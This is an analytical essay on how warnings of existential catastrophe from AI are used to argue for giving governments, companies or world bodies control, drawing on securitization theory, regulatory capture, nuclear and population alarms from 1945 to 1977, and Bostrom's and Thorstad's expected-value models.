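# How existential-risk arguments shape policy and who holds control over AI

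## How a warning of catastrophe becomes a demand for control

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic disputed the evidence and the procedure, but agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

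The worry in that case was hacking. Some people make a much larger claim about AI, that it could kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity, and many of them conclude that someone must have power over it now, whether a company, a regulator, a national government or a world body. This raises three questions with separate answers: whether the danger is real, whether the proposed remedy would reduce it, and whether this particular body should hold the power to apply the remedy.

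### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), illustrated the importance of permanence with a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. It would be horrific, but it would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature, since the universe will not support life for ever.

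Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) listed four classes of existential catastrophe. Humanity might die out early, survive but never reach the technological level open to it, reach that level in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. The wider list complicates the case for preventing catastrophe by concentrating power, because a world authority that averted extinction but then became a permanent dictatorship would plausibly be an existential catastrophe itself.

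Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the most important consideration in our decisions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) split the strong view into a claim about value and a claim about what people ought to do. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. Their case rests on expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and on the very large number of people who may live later.

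Greaves and MacAskill argue from decisions about how a society or an individual should spend money and how a person should choose a career. Their argument doesn't address who should govern a technology, which is a different kind of decision. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen also finds plausible grounds for denying that their claim about value implies their claim about what we ought to do, at least for the kinds of improvement that Greaves and MacAskill discuss.

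It is also possible to fear extinction without being a longtermist at all. The death of everyone now alive would be bad enough.

### The argument, step by step

The reasoning that leads from a warning to a demand for power usually leaves some of its premises unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Unless someone acts, a catastrophe is likely.
2. The catastrophe would be so bad that preventing it outweighs other concerns.
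3. Measure M would prevent it.
4. Only actor A can carry out M.
5. So A should have the power to carry out M now.

Tests of how AI models behave, forecasts and expert surveys all provide evidence about whether a catastrophe is likely, but they rarely settle the question. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had looked into the matter typically put existential risk from all causes this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment. Even a reader who accepts the 20 per cent figure cannot infer from it whether a licensing rule (one requiring official permission to train or release a model) would stop dangerous models or merely move their developers abroad, or whether a ministry, a court, a treaty body or a company should run the scheme.

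A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and *q* the probability that remains once A carries out M. Let *r* be the added probability that A, once it has the power, causes some other permanent disaster, for example by making its own rule irreversible. If a catastrophe of either kind would destroy value *V*, then giving A the power has an expected benefit of

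(*p* − *q* − *r*) × *V*.

*V* multiplies the whole bracket, so a more valuable future makes a good transfer of power better and a bad one worse, but cannot turn one into the other. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, M lowers it to 8, and A adds 3 percentage points. The total risk rises to 11 per cent. If *p* is instead 20 per cent and M again removes a fifth of it, the total falls to 19 per cent and the transfer is worth making. Evidence about the danger matters because the size of the danger limits how much good any remedy could do, but judging the transfer also requires estimates of how well M works and how dangerous A would be. Even then, another actor B might carry out M equally well with a smaller *r*.

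The formula leaves out ordinary costs such as lost liberty or delayed medicines, as the second step of the argument permits. Bostrom did not go quite that far. In the 2013 paper he proposed maxipok, the rule that we should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but only as a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends.

Bostrom also has an argument for taking small risks seriously. If an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at almost nothing, the chance of a hidden error in the analysis may be larger than that estimate, and may account for most of the real risk. This is a good reason to distrust assurances that a technology is safe, and equally to distrust assurances that a regulator with sweeping powers is safe.

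A defender of acting now can argue that institutions take years to build and that nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards. That is a good reason to build the capacity to act, but a weaker reason to give control to any particular holder. Bostrom's list of policy implications includes the ability to "mobilise a strong global coordinated response", but does not specify who would command it.

People argued from ends to means long before AI. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the political scientist Ole Wæver quotes Thomas Hobbes on the sovereign: "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". Hobbes also made the sovereign the judge of both the means of defence and the threats to peace. Whoever holds power under this arrangement also decides whether the danger exists, and so whether the power is still necessary.

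### What an actor can gain

"Power" refers to at least three different gains in these disputes. The first is authority to permit, forbid or command the development and release of AI, which the US government exercised in June 2026. The second is influence over the policy agenda, which means that officials spend their time on this danger instead of another and think about it in the speaker's terms. The third is standing as an expert, which means that officials ask this person or institute what is true and whom else to consult.

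The forms of power that a warning creates often go to different people. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. But the government had the authority to block the models outright, and the company that had voiced those fears lost control of its own product. Expert standing is another form of power, and it is easier to overlook because it involves no orders. Bostrom's 2013 paper suggests that funding the analysis of existential risks may be the most cost-effective way to reduce them today. That is advice to fund Bostrom's own field, though it may also be correct.

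### Securitization

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survival, such as a state, a nation, an economy or the planet's climate, is in mortal danger. The speaker asks for an extraordinary measure, and an audience, which may be the public or a circle of officials, accepts or refuses. Until the audience accepts, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

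In the AI case, the speaker might be a scientist, a minister or the head of an AI company, the threatened object is humanity, and the measure might be a ban on training models above a certain size. If the public is indifferent, all of this remains only a move. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives a smaller example of a move with an uncertain outcome. American officials describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European firms that have had good experiences with the equipment may not accept that description.

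Scholars dispute how much securitization depends on the audience. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on securitization through ambiguous phrases, finds two accounts in the 1998 book. In the first, saying the word "security" is itself the act, much as saying "I do" is at a wedding. In the second, the speaker has to convince people with an argument. The difference matters for measuring securitization, because on the second account a collection of alarming speeches proves very little. A researcher also has to show that the speeches persuaded somebody and that this led to the action taken.

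Wæver argued in 1995 that to call something a security problem is to claim a special right to use whatever means will block it. He worried that power holders can use that claim to gain control of an issue. He also worried that, because the word "security" is associated with war and national defence, using it tends to give the state the leading role, even for a problem like environmental damage where the state may not be the best actor. Humanity is an unusual thing to protect in this framework because it has no government to speak for it, so whoever speaks in its name has to get the authority from somewhere else.

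This account of securitization does not show whether a threat is real. An astronomer who has found an incoming asteroid and a demagogue who has invented an enemy perform the same speech act. Some critics of Buzan and colleagues accept their description of the process but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that the climate crisis is so serious that governments should securitize it. Calling AI warnings "securitization" therefore describes how they work on an audience but does not refute them.

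### What official texts on AI look like

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies the theory to official AI policy in the European Union, the United States and China. Its corpus covers 2023 to 2025 and includes laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive instruments such as US Executive Order 14110, and strategic documents such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The paper gives no count of the documents.

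The method maps which terms keep company with which. Guo and Zhang fused set phrases such as "high risk" into single units, moved a window of 15 units along each text, and recorded which terms fell into the window together. They scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped pairs that scored below 0, with some exceptions for anchor terms such as "safety", and linked the rest into a network. They then measured each term's degree centrality (how many other terms it links to) and eigenvector centrality (whether those terms are well connected).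 They read degree centrality as a sign of what a government treats as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of the means by which it acts.

| | Most connected term | Highest eigenvector centrality | Closest neighbours of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| US | risk (0.388) | education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
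| China | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) | generative synthesis (0.484), labelling (0.460) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the US as a system whose performance needs improving sector by sector, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

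The European result looks solid because "health" falls in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result is weak because "robustness" and "reliability" each fall in only 15 windows, which is what a single appearance of a word produces when the window is 15 units long. One sentence or so is not enough evidence for a claim about how the US understands safety.

A larger difficulty is that Guo and Zhang assume governments have securitized AI and ask what happened next. Neither "existential" nor "extinction" appears among the terms in their tables, and official texts cannot show whether an audience accepted a threat. The top European terms, conformity assessment and notified bodies (the organisations that check products against EU rules), belong to routine product law, which Buzan and colleagues would class as normal politics. The study is still useful on the choice of actor.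 If the three governments did start from a shared alarm, they chose different means of control: certifying bodies in Europe, sectoral agencies in America, and state registration and duties on service providers in China.

### Regulatory capture

Suspicion of AI companies that ask for regulation draws on a different tradition, from economics. Regulatory capture is regulation that an industry obtains or shapes mainly for its own benefit. The usual reference is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in it. Stigler's central thesis was that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it primarily serves them. In the same passage, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he acknowledges that a state may also force regulation on an industry.

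Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that firms want to direct the state's power to coerce, which no company has. They can seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules on rival or complementary products, or fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not their first choice, because newcomers get a share of them, while a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. Firms often succeed because each has a great deal at stake, while an ordinary voter has little reason to study the details of a rule. This imbalance could be worse when the danger is extinction, because many of the people a good rule would protect are not yet born.

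A licence to train AI models would be a barrier to entry in this sense. But Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. One of the article's two statistical studies looked at limits on the size and weight of trucks in American states in the 1930s. Limits were stricter in states where railway freight travelled shorter distances and trucks competed more directly with trains, and Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation. Longer freight routes may be more common in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people and a looser limit makes sense. The data fit rules that protect railways, the public, or both. Stigler assumed that the two interests conflict but never showed it.

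*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes more recent cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. US rules requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may improve health on balance, but they cost so much to satisfy that large firms cope far better than small ones. After the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, many smaller banks left the business.

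An AI company that warns of catastrophe and calls for licensing may profit from the licensing and still be right about the catastrophe. Its financial interest is a good reason to give its claims less weight and look for independent evidence, such as tests by outsiders with no stake in the result. The same is true of a company that calls the danger imaginary and would lose money under the rule. Because a true warning can come with a self-serving remedy, the draft rule needs separate scrutiny to establish whether it exempts models already on the market, whether a small developer could afford to comply, and who can revoke the powers it grants.

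## Nuclear and population alarms, 1945–1977

The atomic bomb gave governments their first full version of the argument that a danger to all humanity justifies new powers. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting the whole technology under an international body. Two decades later, alarm about population growth led some writers to conclude that democracy might have to give way. Both warnings can now be partly checked against later events.

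### A world owner for uranium

In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan to control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the problem of detecting violations. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out whether a lawful mine serves an unlawful end, whereas under a complete ban on national mining, any mine a nation runs is evidence of a violation.

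The consultants therefore wanted ownership as well as inspection. An Atomic Development Authority would control every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, own the refineries and stockpiles, and run the plants that could make bomb material. Nations could operate small research reactors under licence, and later power reactors, using fuel leased from the Authority. This fuel would be "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is impossible, although people believed in it at the time.

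In case the scheme broke down, the report proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no nation would come out far ahead of the others. That gave some protection against the Authority failing, but not against it abusing its position.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the design and added penalties for violations. The five great powers could each veto action by the UN Security Council, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a country that broke the atomic rules. A nation that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and Baruch warned that "to delay may be to die." The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

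Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because only the best-informed body could tell dangerous work from safe work. Much like Hobbes's sovereign, the Authority would have combined legal power with expert standing and judged for itself how far its control needed to reach.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan. It would have banned atomic weapons, required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect, left punishment to each country's own laws and kept the veto. Each side wanted the other to go first, since Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone had a working system for checking the Soviet programme, while Baruch's required the Soviets to submit to a survey of their uranium while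 the Americans still had bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that Moscow would have to show its only two cards, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, before Washington decided whether to continue.

In public, the Soviet government mostly attacked the fifth step of the argument, the choice of who should hold the power. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. This was a reasonable fear because the United States dominated the UN in 1946.

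It was probably not the deciding one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files that show him approving a Soviet call for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after Skobel'tsyn had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, and in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

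The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because Moscow could still veto it in the Security Council. Baruch had spent much of the negotiation insisting that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment. Delegates privately criticised this clause of the American plan as "unrealistic", according to Time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the UN's voting rules.

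Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. American support was also weak, because many officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no urgent need to trade it away. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The case is poor evidence that international control of a dangerous technology must always fail, but it better supports the claim that countries can share a sense of danger and still not trust each other to carry out the remedy.

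### The narrower agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on their bombs throughout the talks on the Baruch Plan, although the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee's *The Baruch Plan* presents the nuclear arms race as following the plan's failure. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

The agreements governments did accept left nuclear weapons under national control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks civilian nuclear work but does not own the world's uranium. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet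 Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences.

Oppenheimer's group had argued that inspection could not stop nations from building bombs while they ran dangerous plants themselves. India gave that view some support in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Even so, far fewer countries have built the bomb than many people feared, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The claim that only international ownership of the plants could prevent disaster now looks too strong. It is much harder to say how much of the credit belongs to treaties, deterrence, luck or the early warnings themselves, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without those warnings.

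### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed a similar remedy before the diplomats did. In *The Atomic Bomb*, begun three days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) argued that either war or civilisation must end, and that ending war required an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He doubted that either Washington or Moscow would consent. He added that a more imperialistic America could use its temporary lead to force other countries to disarm, and that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief".

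Russell soon recommended something close to this. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a December 1947 speech in which he wanted a Western alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. He expected Moscow to give in. Reports of the speech differ on how destructive he said another world war would be. In NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, he says that one fought with atomic bombs would probably end all life, while in The Spectator's report (1947) he says that a few Patagonians might survive.

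Scholars still argue over whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins says it did, conditionally, and that until 1948 Russell publicly expected the threat to work. In a private letter of May 1948, though, Russell wrote that the Russians would probably not yield without war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, answers that a threat meant to prevent war differs from a call for war, much as a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession is not asking for an execution. That is a fair defence of Russell's intentions but a weaker defence of the policy, because, as Russell conceded in 1959, nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

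Some simple algebra shows why Russell could lose confidence in Soviet compliance and still favour the threat. Let *c* be the chance that Moscow gives in, *W* the harm of a short war now, *h* the chance of a much worse war later, and *L* the harm that the later war would do. If a successful threat or a quick victory removes the later danger, threatening is better than waiting whenever

(1 − *c*) × *W* < *h* × *L*.

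If *L* is the end of civilisation and *W* is a brief war, the inequality can hold even when *c* is zero. The argument then depends almost entirely on *h*, which was a guess, and on the assumption that a world government imposed by force would be stable and tolerable.

Russell was not alone. Several American generals favoured preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic sites unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, which had begun as a proposal for peaceful control.

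There were other options. Einstein wanted to found a world government, without the Soviets if necessary, and keep membership open to them. The diplomat George Kennan proposed patient containment and warned that public threats could make it impossible for Moscow to back down. In 1948 Russell described the choice, if Soviet aggression persisted, as war before Moscow had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Four decades of armed rivalry followed without a nuclear war, an outcome Russell had not listed. This doesn't prove that *h* was small, since the two sides may have been lucky.

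### Famine forecasts and the case for coercion

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in that decade, but famine killed a few million people worldwide. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion. India, which Ehrlich had thought could not soon feed itself, raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely thanks to new high-yielding varieties, fertiliser and irrigation.

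Worry about food and population helped pay for the plant breeding behind those harvests, so the wider alarm deserves some credit for averting the famine. Ehrlich's forecast deserves much less. The new wheat was already in Indian fields when his book appeared, and he had predicted that no crash programme could prevent the disaster, so the success of one does not vindicate his forecast.

Ehrlich's error does not mean that every other warning of catastrophe is wrong. He was wrong mainly about crop yields and how fast farmers would adopt new seed, which has no bearing on whether a nuclear war or an AI system could kill billions. Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long criticised environmental alarm, offers a more useful lesson for the AI debate, which is to examine how each predicted catastrophe would happen and the assumptions behind the numbers.

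The population alarm also produced arguments about who should have power. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin rejected the freedom to have as many children as one likes and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Ehrlich went further in his book, defending what he called "coercion in a good cause" in India. He argued that when an Indian official suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Washington should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters and surgical instruments.

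In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner concluded that humanity might survive population growth, nuclear weapons and environmental limits only under governments that could command more obedience than democracies can. He did not welcome this conclusion. It depended on authoritarian rulers using their power to address the threats that justified it, and doing so effectively.

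### India's Emergency

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a national emergency in June 1975, two weeks after a court voided her election to parliament. The government officially cited "internal disturbance", not population, and it jailed opponents and censored the press. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, then became the main force behind a mass sterilisation drive.

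Indian officials had sterilisation quotas to meet. To find enough candidates, some withheld teachers' pay or denied people licences and rations, and in places the police rounded men up. Doctors performed about 2.7 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the following year, nearly twice the national target. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Foreign alarm about population growth brought the campaign support from respected figures. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, visited in 1976 and praised the government's resolve.

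Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it, along with her own seat. Anger at the sterilisations was especially strong in northern India, where her party collapsed. The number of sterilisations fell below one million the next year. Indian women had between five and six children on average in the late 1960s and have about two now, and most of that fall came after the campaign had ended. The population was growing rapidly, but the claim that only compulsion could slow its growth was wrong. The government had also used its powers for a purpose other than the one for which it took them, a risk that Heilbroner largely left out of his argument.

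### How governments use emergency powers

A writer in New Humanist warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to invoke emergency powers and suspend freedoms. In a 2021 essay for the BBC, Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, called governments' tendency to seize such powers in a crisis the "stomp reflex". The statistical evidence is about averages, so it doesn't show that the response is as close to automatic as the name suggests.

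In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 per cent more likely under a state of emergency. Some of that difference may come from the crises themselves, or from leaders who already meant to weaken their opponents and wanted a pretext.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), tested whether emergency powers help in emergencies. Among natural disasters of similar severity, they found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They favor the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This too is a correlation, and earthquakes and floods are far less severe than extinction, but the finding counts against the assumption that a stronger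 executive will be better at saving lives.

India's Emergency lasted 21 months, and voters could punish those responsible because Gandhi held an election and accepted the result. In 1978 parliament amended the constitution so that future governments could declare a national emergency only on grounds of war, external aggression or armed rebellion, not "internal disturbance". Baruch's Authority would have answered to no electorate, and a global body like the one Bostrom later proposed would need some way other than elections for people to take back its powers.

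## Future lives, expected value and global surveillance, 2003–2019

Russell thought the end of civilisation would be so great a loss that a short war was worth risking to avoid it, but he never tried to quantify that loss. Nick Bostrom did so in 2003, and calculations like his became the core of the expected-value argument for reducing existential risk. In 2019 he described the policing and world government that a sufficiently dangerous invention might require, and this work is harder to reconcile with his 2003 argument than it seems.

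### Counting future lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) began by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If future people are minds simulated on star-powered computers, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

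Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is also the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore judged a one-point reduction in risk to be worth more than 10 million years of delay. He wrote that the rule for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible is "Minimize existential risk!"

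The result depends on counting it as a loss when happy people never come to exist, which many people reject. Person-affecting views hold that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist. On such a view, extinction in 2003 would have deprived about six billion people of an average of 40 years of life each, a loss Bostrom placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian may also want technology sooner, because people now alive might live long enough to benefit from drastic life extension. Counting every possible future person can justify a very long pause in AI development for a small gain in safety, but somebody who counts only the living has to weigh that gain against the deaths from old age during the pause.

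In the 2013 paper Bostrom used a much smaller future, confined to Earth. Suppose that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. That makes

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Suppose an action lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Nobody could measure a change in risk that small, yet by this calculation the action would outweigh almost anything else a person could do.

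Bostrom repeated the exercise with 10⁵² simulated lives. He gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, assumed a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and valued the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. The error doesn't change his conclusion, since either number is more than large enough to support it. That is a reason for unease, because the calculation is a weak test of a conclusion that can survive an error of ten orders of magnitude. Bostrom conceded in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

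Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism uses such calculations to compare saving lives today with reducing extinction risk. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, money that would certainly save one life today does more good when spent on extinction risk, provided it lowers that risk by more than 10⁻¹⁶, or one part in ten quadrillion. Their claim about value requires only that some available option exceed a threshold like this by a wide margin. One of their examples, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, is a favourable case because astronomers can use craters and telescope observations to estimate roughly how often large impacts happen. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists from which to estimate what a safety programme or a new regulator would achieve.

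That gap is dangerous when people use such claims to seek power. A minister who wants new powers can claim to lower extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ as easily as a scientist can, and nobody can check either claim. Bostrom warned in a 2013 paper that people could exploit speculative talk of risk to justify aggression, "potentially oppressive security bureaucracies" or limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall. In another note, he suggested that society might keep its total amount of fear roughly constant by worrying more about extinction and less about smaller dangers such as the occasional terrorist attack, though it is hard to see who could arrange this.

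### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculation counts the whole of the next billion years as the benefit of averting a danger today, although humanity would still have to survive every later danger to enjoy them. The philosopher David Thorstad includes those later dangers in the calculation in *High risk, low reward* (2023). The paper starts from a simple model devised by Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

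Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value *v*, that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing has value afterwards. If humanity survives the present century, it gets that century's value, plus the next century's if it survives that one too, and so on:

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and so adds *fr* to the chance of surviving. The expected gain is

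*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on *r*, because a higher *r* means that the cut removes more risk but the future it protects is worth less. If *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, the action lowers this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18. That adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

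Bostrom assumes a billion people on Earth, or 10⁹ lives a century. If existential risk stays at 20 per cent a century, surviving this one is worth an expected five centuries, or 5 × 10⁹ lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 50 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million in his original calculation.

Thorstad tried several changes that might support the larger figure. Comparing equal cuts in percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist, because one point off a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.05*v* and one point off a 2 per cent risk is worth 0.5*v*. Letting the value of each century grow helps. If the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times as much as this one, a 10 per cent cut from a 20 per cent risk gains 0.5*v*, and if it is worth *n*² times as much, 4.5*v*. Even an action that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would gain only about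 0.56*v*. None of these gains is astronomical, and in every case a lower starting risk makes the action more valuable. In a blog summary of the paper, Thorstad points out that people who make alarming forecasts to show that existential risk matters more than anything else may be strengthening their opponents' case.

A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still an enormous amount of good, and Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes Thorstad acknowledging that existential threats still deserve to be taken seriously. But on this model, the value of prevention is no longer large enough to make every other concern negligible. The second step of the argument for giving someone power, that prevention outweighs other concerns, often depends on treating them as negligible.

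### A time of perils

The usual reply is that risk will not stay high for ever. Humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it has the means to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage them. If it survives this period, a great many very safe centuries could follow.

Thorstad's model can accommodate this. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries and let *S* be the value of the safe future after it. Cutting this century's risk then gains

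*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*,

plus a small amount, never more than *fv*, for the dangerous centuries themselves. The middle factor is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, *S* is 999*v* and the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*. (The text of Thorstad's paper prints 160 for this case, but the formula and the accompanying table both give 16.) The table below shows his results for a 10 per cent cut when the present risk is 20 per cent.

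| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

The astronomical argument therefore holds only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is extremely low. In Thorstad's analogy, a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If they faced the same daily chance for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time left.

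Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a single world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government is now, and the argument needs a far larger change. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad answers that the feared dangers come mainly from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

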